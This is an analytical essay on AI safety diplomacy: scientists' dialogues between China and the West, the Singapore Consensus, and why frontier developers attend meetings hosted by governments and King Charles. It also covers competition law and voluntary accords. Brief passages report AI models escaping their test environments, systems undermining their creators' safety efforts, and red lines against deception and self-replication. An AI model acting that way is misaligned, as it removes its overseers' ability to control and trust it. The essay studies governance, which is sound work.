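A government can disown an idea that a professor raises at an unofficial meeting, but if a minister proposes it, the other side may quote it back for years. Participants also give up little by attending, because the meetings bind nobody. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several such meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that people speak more candidly at them and feel no need to reach a public consensus.

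Scientists also share a technical language. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect technical discussions to go more smoothly than political ones because technical problems more often have clear right answers. Their guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *International AI safety dialogues*, still advises organisers to provide translators and glossaries. Chinese, for example, uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

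These meetings have become common. Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. Some meetings, known as track 1.5, also include officials. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Global Times, 2026) describes one held in August 2026, convened by an arm of the Chinese Communist Party and an American organisation, the Asia Society. According to the report, about 40 people attended and discussed AI among other subjects.

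### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Russell was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yao and Zhang were professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang had been president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR, an AI safety research organisation, ran the event with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

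Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the dialogues since. The Forum began as a FAR project before becoming independent. It says on the dialogues' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, that it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but it does not name its donors there, so readers cannot check for other conflicts of interest.

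| Meeting | Partners | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI; Ditchley Foundation | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | A ban on AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps build weapons of mass destruction or conducts cyberattacks |
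| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that others can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | – | Protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons |

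The Venice statement is the most detailed. Its signatories wanted an international body to ensure that states register advanced models and set tripwires, or warning signs that trigger action. Developers would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that a system is unlikely to cause harm. New global funds would pay for safety research and eventually reach a third of what the world spends on AI research and development, according to Gardels in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

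By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists had become more worried about existing systems. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had placed most risks in the future, while the Shanghai statement said that some current systems already undermine their creators' safety efforts. The London signatories said that societies were unprepared for AI-assisted cyberattacks and should treat them as a warning about biological misuse and loss of control (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*).

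The Western signatories have included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The Chinese signatories have included Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research endorsed the Beijing red lines, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice. Gardels is therefore too generous in calling the group "disinterested scientists."

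The founders relied on their prestige to convene meetings, since they could neither pay governments nor punish them. In China, they also needed partners with official connections. The Beijing Academy of AI, for example, receives money from the central and city governments, according to Guest and colleagues.

### Advice for organisers

The IAPS guide appeared on 31 October 2023, the date of the Ditchley statement. It covers meetings that include American and Chinese experts but no official representatives, and focus on AI systems whose goals differ from what people want. The table lists its main recommendations alongside the problems they are meant to prevent.

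| Practice | Risk |
|---|---|
| Take money from non-partisan sources | One side thinks the dialogue is biased and stays away or ignores the results |
| Seek the truth together, by asking open questions and working on technical problems | Participants bargain as if they were negotiating for their countries |
| Choose constructive participants who will follow the rules | Discussions become unproductive, or someone gives away technical details |
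| Invite people from other countries | Outsiders see the meeting as part of the US-China contest and accuse participants of helping an adversary |
| Keep secret who said what | People speak guardedly, or a good proposal suffers from its author's reputation |
| Explain how little influence some participants have | Trust suffers when a participant's employer does the opposite of what the participant said |

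The authors' advice is sensible but largely untested. They drew on three earlier cases (the Pugwash conferences, the Asilomar conference and a series of workshops on AI ethics), handbooks on track two diplomacy, and their own experience. They acknowledge that their search for cases was unsystematic, that the handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, and that they had little experience with AI safety dialogues.

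The dialogues follow much of the guide's advice, but they do not independently confirm it, because Heide, who co-wrote the guide, now runs the Safe AI Forum. The Forum has departed from the advice in places. The guide suggests relatively neutral locations such as Singapore and Switzerland, but four of the five meetings took place in Britain or China.

In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues combined desk research with a survey and interviews of experts. They sorted the answers by the conditions for cooperation, the mechanisms that might work under those conditions, and the likely results. They focused on Latin America and used the African Union's members for comparison.

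Their experts thought that cooperation in the near future was most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared classification of risks, because none of these requires anyone to reveal sensitive details. The last two closely match the topics the United States and China left for their November 2026 talks. The experts trusted academics and civil society most, though they thought these groups lacked the power to shape results. They trusted companies least, mainly because of the profit motive and a lack of transparency. Ebner and colleagues still want companies to take part, but recommend inviting people who build the models instead of policy staff.

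These findings show what experts believe would work. They do not measure whether any informal meeting has changed a government's policy.

### Standing borrowed from governments

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus combine the authority of scientists with that of governments. The countries at Bletchley commissioned the report, which Bengio chairs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the February 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full discretion over the content. The British government published this edition with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

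This arrangement makes it easy for rivals to take part, since a government can nominate an expert without accepting any of the findings. China was among the countries that took part in the report, probably partly for the recognition. China Daily highlighted passages on the country's 24.2% share of notable AI models in 2024 and on its framework for AI safety.

Singapore's government itself convened scientists for a first exchange on AI safety research in April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026. Each led to a "Singapore Consensus" on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, all in a personal capacity.

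The subject was narrow enough for competitors to discuss. The consensus covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, how societies can withstand misuse and failures that were not prevented. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. Casper and Mindermann argue that sharing such research puts competitors at little disadvantage, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

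The three projects draw on many of the same people. Eight of the 14 members of Singapore's steering committee had signed at least one statement from the International Dialogues, and Bengio and Russell have been involved in both since the start. When the projects reach similar conclusions, it is partly because the same experts are repeating their views.

### Evidence of influence on official talks

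Beran's account of the military talks is strong evidence that ideas can pass from unofficial meetings into official ones, because she worked in government and describes both steps. But the ideas were not about AI, and she is about to lead an organisation that runs unofficial dialogues.

There is moderate evidence that unofficial talks influenced the 2024 understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told KPBS that it was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" among unofficial participants. Such talks did take place, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security. But the understanding required so little of the two presidents that they might have reached it without help.

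No participant in the International Dialogues is known to have moved into government as a result. The closest case is the China AI Safety and Development Association, the Chinese counterpart to a safety institute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Fu, Yao and Xue as key figures in it, and all three signed statements from the dialogues. In 2025 a Chinese official confirmed that the association had government support. The evidence for the dialogues' influence here is also moderate, because all three were prominent before the dialogues began and Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s.

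There is a similar link in Singapore. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at the regulator that organised the 2026 exchange, signed the Venice statement in September 2024, seven months before Singapore held its first exchange. The dialogue may have encouraged Singapore to hold it, but the country often hosts international meetings and needed little prompting.

Shared phrases are weaker evidence. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Concordia AI cited the Beijing red lines, and ministers named a model that copies itself without permission as a possible severe risk. But researchers and companies were already discussing that danger, and China did not sign the ministers' statement. The Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good. China's premier, Li Qiang, later said that AI itself should be an international public good, which is mainly an argument for sharing the technology.

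Unofficial meetings may have contributed to the US-China incident channel. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. In May 2026, Chinese experts publicly proposed ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents (Concordia AI), and four months later the governments agreed to set up a channel. The evidence that the unofficial work influenced this agreement is weak to moderate. The order of events is consistent with influence, but a hotline is an obvious idea that the governments could have had on their own, and the attack on Hugging Face, which happened between the proposal and the agreement, could also have prompted them to act.

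The dialogues have given scientists access to officials. Participants met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai discussions. In Shanghai in 2025, Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official summaries do not specify which AI risks they discussed, according to Concordia AI, so these meetings are not evidence that anyone changed a policy.

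### Objections and the organisers' replies

One fair objection is that the participants lack authority. Kimmel finds a wide gap between the AI safety community and former negotiators. Some in the community imagine a US-China deal to pause AI training by 2029, while the negotiators have struggled to agree on much less. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain China. Friendly discussions among scientists could therefore give them false hope about what their governments will agree to.

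The IAPS paper replies that dialogues are a stepping stone towards official cooperation, and that participants should understand the limits of each other's influence. This is a good defence of a meeting that tests ideas, but a poor one if organisers present a statement by Chinese professors as China's position. Guest and colleagues add that Chinese participants usually have closer government ties than Americans. These ties may help their views reach officials, but may also limit what they can say.

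Another objection is that meetings might spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI. The guide warns that laboratories might refuse to send people, that progress might speed up before safety research is ready, and that more groups might gain dangerous abilities. It recommends choosing participants carefully, focusing on concepts and setting rules against sharing technical specifics. This advice conflicts somewhat with the guide's recommendation to hold technical sessions, since a discussion detailed enough to settle a question may also help someone build more powerful AI.

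Governments may even want some information to leak. Former US officials quoted by Chow support official AI safety talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese organisers could reasonably worry that American guests at unofficial meetings are seeking the same insight.

The meetings can also serve as publicity, since a laboratory or government that hosts Nobel laureates looks responsible whether or not it changes anything. The guide's best answer is that a published summary shows each side that experts on the other side are worried too. That could make both sides less likely to skip precautions out of fear that their rival will.

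There is also some evidence of action. Days after co-hosting the 2025 dialogue, the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a risk framework with red lines for cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and it tested 18 leading models against them. This work was more than publicity, although a laboratory that writes its own red lines can make them lenient.

### How far to trust participants' accounts

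Participants are usually reliable about dates, places and signatures, though they make mistakes. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, says the first dialogue was at Bletchley Park, but it was at Ditchley Park.

They are less reliable about their own influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), published by FAR, Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have used the dialogues' statements to write policies and regulations. He may be right, but names no policy. The organisers also report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines, which is to be expected when officials receive famous visitors. Concordia AI's newsletter is more careful, but Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, and Concordia helped to write the Shanghai laboratory's framework.

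These claims of influence are hard to check because the confidentiality rule that lets people speak freely also prevents outsiders from learning who proposed an idea and who rejected it. A claim is more credible if an official who received the idea confirms it, particularly one with no stake in the dialogue's reputation.

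## Why private AI developers attend, and whether the three kinds of convenor fit them

A senior OpenAI executive might be able to change how the company trains its next model, which a professor who signs a statement at an unofficial dialogue cannot do. Heads of state and government have therefore invited the frontier developers to meetings since 2023, and the companies have often attended. The rank of the people they sent roughly indicates how much they valued each invitation.

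| Meeting | Convenor | Who came | What the convenor could offer or withhold | What the companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | President Biden | Seven companies; some chief executives, otherwise presidents or heads of global affairs | Public credit, a say in coming rules | Eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | 16 companies; mixed ranks, partly online | Publicity, access to leaders | To publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds |
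| Évian, June 2026 | France | Executives of at least six companies, and start-ups | Lunch with the G7 leaders | Nothing reported |
| Dumfries House, 17 September 2026 | King Charles III | Nvidia's chief executive, Google DeepMind's chair, OpenAI's finance chief, Anthropic's head of global affairs | Royal prestige | Nothing that day; ten unsigned principles in December |
| White House, 29 September 2026 | President Trump | The heads of five companies and OpenAI's president | Contracts, export permission, freedom from new rules | Four layers of controls and audits |

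### Promises in Washington and Seoul, lunch in Évian

President Biden announced the first set of promises on 21 July 2023, with representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives, OpenAI and Microsoft their presidents, and Google and Meta their heads of global affairs. The companies promised, among other things, to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, and to help people recognise AI-generated material. They intended the promises to last until regulations on much the same subjects came into force.

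It is hard to tell how much government pressure lay behind these promises. Officials were preparing an executive order on AI. Eight days before the announcement, The Washington Post had reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, was investigating OpenAI. Google and Meta were already fighting federal competition lawsuits. Nobody has shown that the White House used any of this to get a company to sign. Large technology companies nearly always have some dispute with the federal government, so an open dispute may raise suspicion of coercion without confirming it.

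The Seoul commitments went further. Sixteen companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

The leading companies gave up less than it seems, though this was a lot to promise two hosts who could offer little in return. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement, so for them the commitments mostly put a similar burden on competitors. Every company also chose its own thresholds. Several had not published a framework by the deadline, and the hosts could do little about it.

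France's lunch for the G7 leaders asked even less of the companies, whose executives could talk to the people who write the rules without signing anything. Tanner and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI among the guests, and give the topics as regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. They report no promise by any company. The nine declarations the leaders adopted at the summit left out the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which developers describe their safety practices, although a new version had appeared in May.

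### Dumfries House

King Charles cannot award a contract, investigate a company or pass a law, so his meeting is the closest of the five to one that developers attend for prestige alone.

The king also issued his invitations before the alarm of mid-September. Eastern Eye reported that the plan was already weeks old when Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September. On 8 September, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) named Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as guests, so Amodei's essay cannot explain why they accepted. The attack on Hugging Face in July might have influenced them. Stan also cited a Politico report that the king would listen to his roughly 30 guests rather than give his own views. As it turned out, he asked them whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late".

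Huang's invitation had a longer history. In November 2025, ten months before inviting him, the king presented him with an engineering prize at St James's Palace, something few convenors can do. According to LBC's *King discusses AI risks with Nvidia founder and top scientists*, the king greeted him with "I need to talk to you" and handed him a copy of the AI safety speech he had sent to the Bletchley summit. Huang recalled that the king had also wanted to raise the subject at an earlier state dinner.

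But Huang had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Britain. *Trump's tech billionaire cohort and their royal welcome* (Hagopian, 2025) describes a royal banquet that Huang, Sam Altman and Apple's Tim Cook attended during Trump's state visit in September 2025. Around the same time, Nvidia pledged to invest £11 billion in Britain and Microsoft pledged £22 billion. The king didn't control this money, but a company with a large British investment has some reason to accept an invitation from Britain's head of state.

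The guests' ranks suggest that royal prestige has limits in whom it can attract. OpenAI sent its finance chief, and Anthropic sent Tino Cuéllar, its head of global affairs, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis, who stepped down in August from running Google's AI efforts, came as Google DeepMind's chair. So none of the three frontier developers sent the person in charge of its AI work. Nvidia's Huang was the only sitting chief executive among the four main technology guests, and his company's main business is selling chips to the others.

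Huang attended but did not support a slowdown. According to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026), he spoke after the king and said that each company should hold back an unsafe product and "keep engineering". A joint slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's sales, so he had good reason to argue for leaving the decision to individual companies. The trip was probably worthwhile for him because he could make that case in front of a king, a minister and his own customers.

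Buckingham Palace confirmed that China was also represented but gave no details, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026). The Greek news site Reporter.gr, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, identified the guest as the chair of China's expert committee on AI governance. Such an adviser can attend without committing the Chinese government to anything.

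### What the king's meeting produced

For 11 weeks after the meeting, the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that had hosted the first of the scientists' dialogues, ran confidential discussions among the participants. On 4 December it published the resulting ten Dumfries House Principles on AI, and the king held a reception for the contributors at Buckingham Palace. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, notes that Dumfries House often hosts summits on nature and sustainability. The principles reflect that interest by requiring AI to serve the environment as well as people.

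Several of the principles could matter if applied. Developers and deployers would share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", and people would make the actual decision, not just formally approve it, whenever an AI system might kill or convict somebody. The document also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. Scientists had proposed similar red lines in Beijing in 2024, but this time OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia took part in the drafting.

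It is less clear what the companies have accepted. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that they agreed to the principles. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) adds that royal sources cited the companies' help with drafting and their attendance at the reception as signs of voluntary support, but that none formally signed the principles. A company that later ignores one can therefore truthfully say that it only helped write it.

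The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. James Arroyo, the foundation's director, credits the king's "unique convening power" with making the gathering possible. He is not neutral, since his organisation ran the talks, but it is hard to think of another British charity that could have assembled the same guests in its own name.

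In WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey attributes the king's success to the cachet of visiting Buckingham Palace and to Britain's position as an early pioneer of AI that is not competing with the United States and China. If the second reason matters, part of the prestige belongs to the country, and a British prime minister might share it.

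More companies came in December, including Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Arm, but some sent more junior people. Anthropic sent Liam Booth-Smith, its regional policy chief, and OpenAI sent George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs its work with governments. Huang did not attend, though he had appeared before a Senate committee the previous day and had more urgent problems to deal with.

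### The White House accord

On 29 September, 12 days after the king's meeting in Scotland, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI sent more senior people than they had sent to Scotland. Anthropic sent its chief executive instead of its head of global affairs, and OpenAI sent its president instead of its finance chief. Huang attended both events.

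The comparison is useful because the companies, the subject and the month were the same, but the difference still has several possible explanations. Most of the executives work in the United States, so Washington was an easier trip than Ayrshire. They also knew that the president wanted signatures, which only someone senior could give him. But the president can also do much more to help or harm their businesses, which probably explains a large part of the difference.

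The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

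Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient evaluator and still comply. Microsoft and Amazon joined Biden's commitments in 2023 but did not sign this accord, and it is unclear whether Trump invited them.

The government had considerable power over the companies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Over the summer the government also held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Tanner and colleagues. Cameron Kerry, a co-author, called the action an embargo that damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI. Nvidia needs export licences from Washington to sell its better chips to China. Federal agencies can also open investigations,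 which take up a company's time and money even if the agencies find nothing.

However, developers needed no licence to train or release a model, so Trump could not threaten to refuse one. There is no public report that he threatened to cancel a contract or delay a model if an executive refused to sign. But the companies knew what the government could do to them, and a sensible executive would take that into account without a warning.

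The companies also had their own reasons to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments, and publicly promising audits was an easy way to reassure customers. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and the accord supported his argument against new safety rules. It also gave the companies terms they probably preferred to anything a legislature would write.

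The accord is therefore the closest of the five cases to coercion, but it is not a clear example. It looks more like a bargain between a president who did not want to regulate and companies that did not much want regulation. One of those companies, Anthropic, had recently learned how much he could harm it. Proving coercion would require a message from an official linking a contract, an investigation or a release to the signature.

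### Companies that ask for talks

Governments usually decide whether to accept an invitation to AI talks, but frontier developers have also asked governments to host them. In May 2023, three chief executives urged Sunak to hold a summit. That July, Jack Clark of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that the world could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 went further than Clark had. It proposed, among other things, that companies and countries agree on a coordinated plan for slowing down. Boston 25 News reported that the essay followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with human life. A second Anthropic researcher gave a similar warning, according to Global News. Staff cannot convene governments, but they can make it embarrassing for their employer to stay silent,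 and a laboratory loses much of its value if its best researchers leave.

Altman soon supported Amodei. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, partly supported him, saying that she would ask AI companies to consider slowing down. The two governments that mattered most were less receptive. Trump rejected the idea the next day, and Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at Beijing.

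The Chinese suspicion is understandable. According to The National, Amodei has also pushed for export controls, including a new measure to limit China's access to chips. He may sincerely believe that both policies make the world safer, but an official in Beijing would see an American executive who wants China to have fewer chips and wants everyone to slow down while his own company is near the front. Under the earlier decision rule, an invitation that begins with a request to slow down would carry a high burden, C, for China.

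A company's request can be both self-interested and sincere. A company that wants to slow down needs to know that its rivals will too, and the simplest way to find out would be to ask them.

### Why rivals cannot simply meet

Competition law makes that conversation risky. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its benefits. An agreement by several laboratories to stop training for three months might count as a limit on output. No court appears to have decided the question, and few company lawyers would want to argue the first case.

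Saying that the purpose was safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition is harmful. Informal government approval is not enough either. In 1940 the court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to keep prices up, although the companies claimed that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it.

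Regulators have reason to be suspicious, because companies have used cooperation on safety or pollution to avoid competing. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

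Competition law is a smaller obstacle to other kinds of meeting. Rivals may generally lobby a government together, and American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and its members have since agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. A company can also pause on its own, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Rivals can therefore discuss safety, and competition law mainly threatens the agreement that would cost them the most, a joint limit on what they build.

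An example with invented numbers shows how the law affects the decision. Suppose a month's pause would give a laboratory safety benefits worth 5 if every laboratory paused, and would cost it 2 in lost business. Each laboratory would then gain 3 from a joint pause. If one laboratory paused alone, the benefit would be only 1 and the lost business 8, leaving it worse off by 7. Every laboratory would therefore like a joint pause, but none will start one. Now suppose the risk of fines and lawsuits costs each laboratory that joins a private agreement another 4. The value of a joint pause to each laboratory falls from 3 to −1, so none joins.

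A government can remove the legal risk that developers face under competition law. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already provides a limited version. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against competition claims. Companies cannot arrange this protection themselves, because officials sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings. The government used the law in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether a pause in AI training would qualify.

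Legal protection is therefore one of the resources a convenor can bring, but only a few convenors have it. King Charles could bring rivals together to discuss principles, but he could not protect them legally if they agreed to stop training. The US government could protect them only under American law, so a worldwide pause would also need the cooperation of European and other authorities. Even with an exemption, laboratories would be tempted to cheat, because one that kept training while the others paused could take their customers. Each would therefore want some way to check on the rest.

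The signatories of the White House accord promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Such meetings are much easier to defend legally than a joint pause, because industries set technical standards all the time. But the companies' lawyers will probably want to see the agenda in advance, and if an executive suggests that everyone delay their next model, the others may leave the room.

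### Where companies do not fit the classification

The three kinds of convenor were easiest to apply to governments deciding whether to attend a meeting, but private developers differ in ways that affect almost every part of that decision.

A frontier developer owns the system under discussion. Anthropic, for example, can change its training plans within a week of promising to, which may make a company's promise more valuable than a minister's. But a company's promise is also easier to withdraw, because no parliament has to repeal it and a new chief executive may feel no duty to honour it.

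An executive's title doesn't reliably show whether they can make such a promise. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can commit his company almost alone. A finance or policy chief can promise to report back. Investors and the researchers who have to carry out a costly pledge may object to it. Diplomats face similar constraints from their ministries, but other governments understand those better than they understand how a start-up's board is structured.

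Even a chief executive speaks for only one company, so the six signatures on the accord do not bind Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese laboratory. Nvidia trains some models of its own, but it influences safety mainly through the chips it sells, which the accord's four layers barely cover. A convenor who brings together the most famous companies may still leave out the next one to build a dangerous model.

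The classification also treats convenors and guests as separate, but in these cases they often overlap. Governments buy AI and promote their national companies, as France did by seating the French developer Mistral at the G7 lunch. Britain wants investment from the firms it asks to accept testing. People also move between the two sides. Sunak, who convened Bletchley, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Booth-Smith, who represented Anthropic at Buckingham Palace, had been Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street. Cuéllar led a think tank that helped British officials prepare for Bletchley, and he represented a company at Dumfries House.

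This makes it hard to say who persuaded whom, though none of it is improper in itself, and people who have worked on both sides may be good at arranging talks. The companies asked for the Bletchley summit and helped draft the Dumfries House Principles. Under the accord they will also convene each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union were both hosts and guests when their experts met in Geneva in 1958.

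### A defence of the classification

Despite these differences, companies seem to respond to the same incentives as governments. Royal attention helped bring Huang to Scotland, just as a seat among the leading AI powers helped bring a Chinese vice-minister to Bletchley. The chance to speak to G7 leaders attracted executives to Évian. A company that depends on federal contracts or export licences has to consider how staying away might harm it, as a small state does when the United States invites it.

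The classification draws on schemes by Etzioni, Wood and Gray, who were all writing about organisations rather than states. Standing, penalties and rewards are general ways to influence somebody's decision. On this view, the differences between a company and a state change how strong each influence is, but they don't require a new category. Competition law fits too, since it adds to the burden of attending some meetings and gives governments a valuable exemption to offer.

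This defence explains attendance well, but it doesn't explain whose idea the meeting was. When companies themselves ask for the talks, Wood and Gray's scheme is still needed alongside the three kinds of convenor.

### Is the home government the real invitee?

A more serious challenge is that the companies may not be making the decision. On this view, an American developer attends only the talks and makes only the promises that Washington accepts, so a foreign convenor that writes to Anthropic is in effect seeking the White House's approval.

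The events of 2026 give this view some support. A government that can delay a model's release can decide which foreign partners receive it. Reporter.gr adds that neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor any other such institute outside the United States received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. The British institute normally gets this access through voluntary agreements with the main developers. A British official who wants the next model needs to speak to the US government if Washington prevented the sharing, but is right to keep speaking to Anthropic if the company decided alone.

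The second day at Bletchley also fits the view, because the testing statement made each government responsible for the models developed in its own country. A case from the car industry fits it too. In 2019 the US Justice Department opened a competition investigation into four carmakers that had agreed with California on stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted, then dropped it after about five months. The case shows that a government can use competition law against companies that make an agreement with somebody else.

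The best evidence against the view that the home government is always the real invitee comes from Seoul. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed the frontier safety commitments there, which included a promise about severe risks. China did not join the ministers' statement the next day, although the text was apparently similar. Chinese officials may have quietly approved of Zhipu's decision, perhaps because a company's signature committed Beijing to nothing. But if the view were right, the two decisions should normally match.

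The Dumfries House meeting is weaker evidence. Four American-owned companies attended four days after Trump had rejected a slowdown, and Amodei had called for one without the president's support, so the companies do not repeat everything the White House says. However, Trump may not have cared whether they visited a king, especially one who was asking only for principles. If so, we could infer little about how he would react to a meeting that could restrict American AI.

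Most of the evidence therefore fits a mixed account, in which companies seem free to attend what they like when little is at stake, but their home government matters more as the promise becomes more demanding or affects who can use their models. A convenor who wants executives to discuss principles can invite them directly, but one who wants access to an unreleased American model, or a joint pause, should probably ask the US government first.

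### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most useful cases are those where a company and its home government want different things. If American developers signed a safety text that Washington had openly refused, they would be acting as invitees in their own right. If they withdrew as soon as the White House objected, that would support the view that the government decides. Researchers would need to know what each company had planned before the objection, because a company may use its government as an excuse to avoid a promise it never wanted to make.

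Comparing companies from different countries would also help. Mistral, Cohere and Anthropic all sell language models but come from France, Canada and the United States. If their replies to the same invitation followed their business interests, the classification would need little change. If the replies followed their home governments' positions instead, those governments would look more important. The comparison would be rough, since Anthropic is much larger than the other two.

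Correspondence would be better evidence than either. A host's letters would show whether it asked the White House before inviting American companies, and a company's emails would show whether it sought permission before accepting. For Mythos 5.1, a single dated message might be enough to show who made the decision.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The American developers that helped write the king's principles will then have to decide whether to support something more demanding, and the United States, as a G20 member, will have to take a position too. If the United States refuses and the companies still accept the agreement's terms for their own models, it will be hard to argue that the companies' invitation was really meant for the White House.
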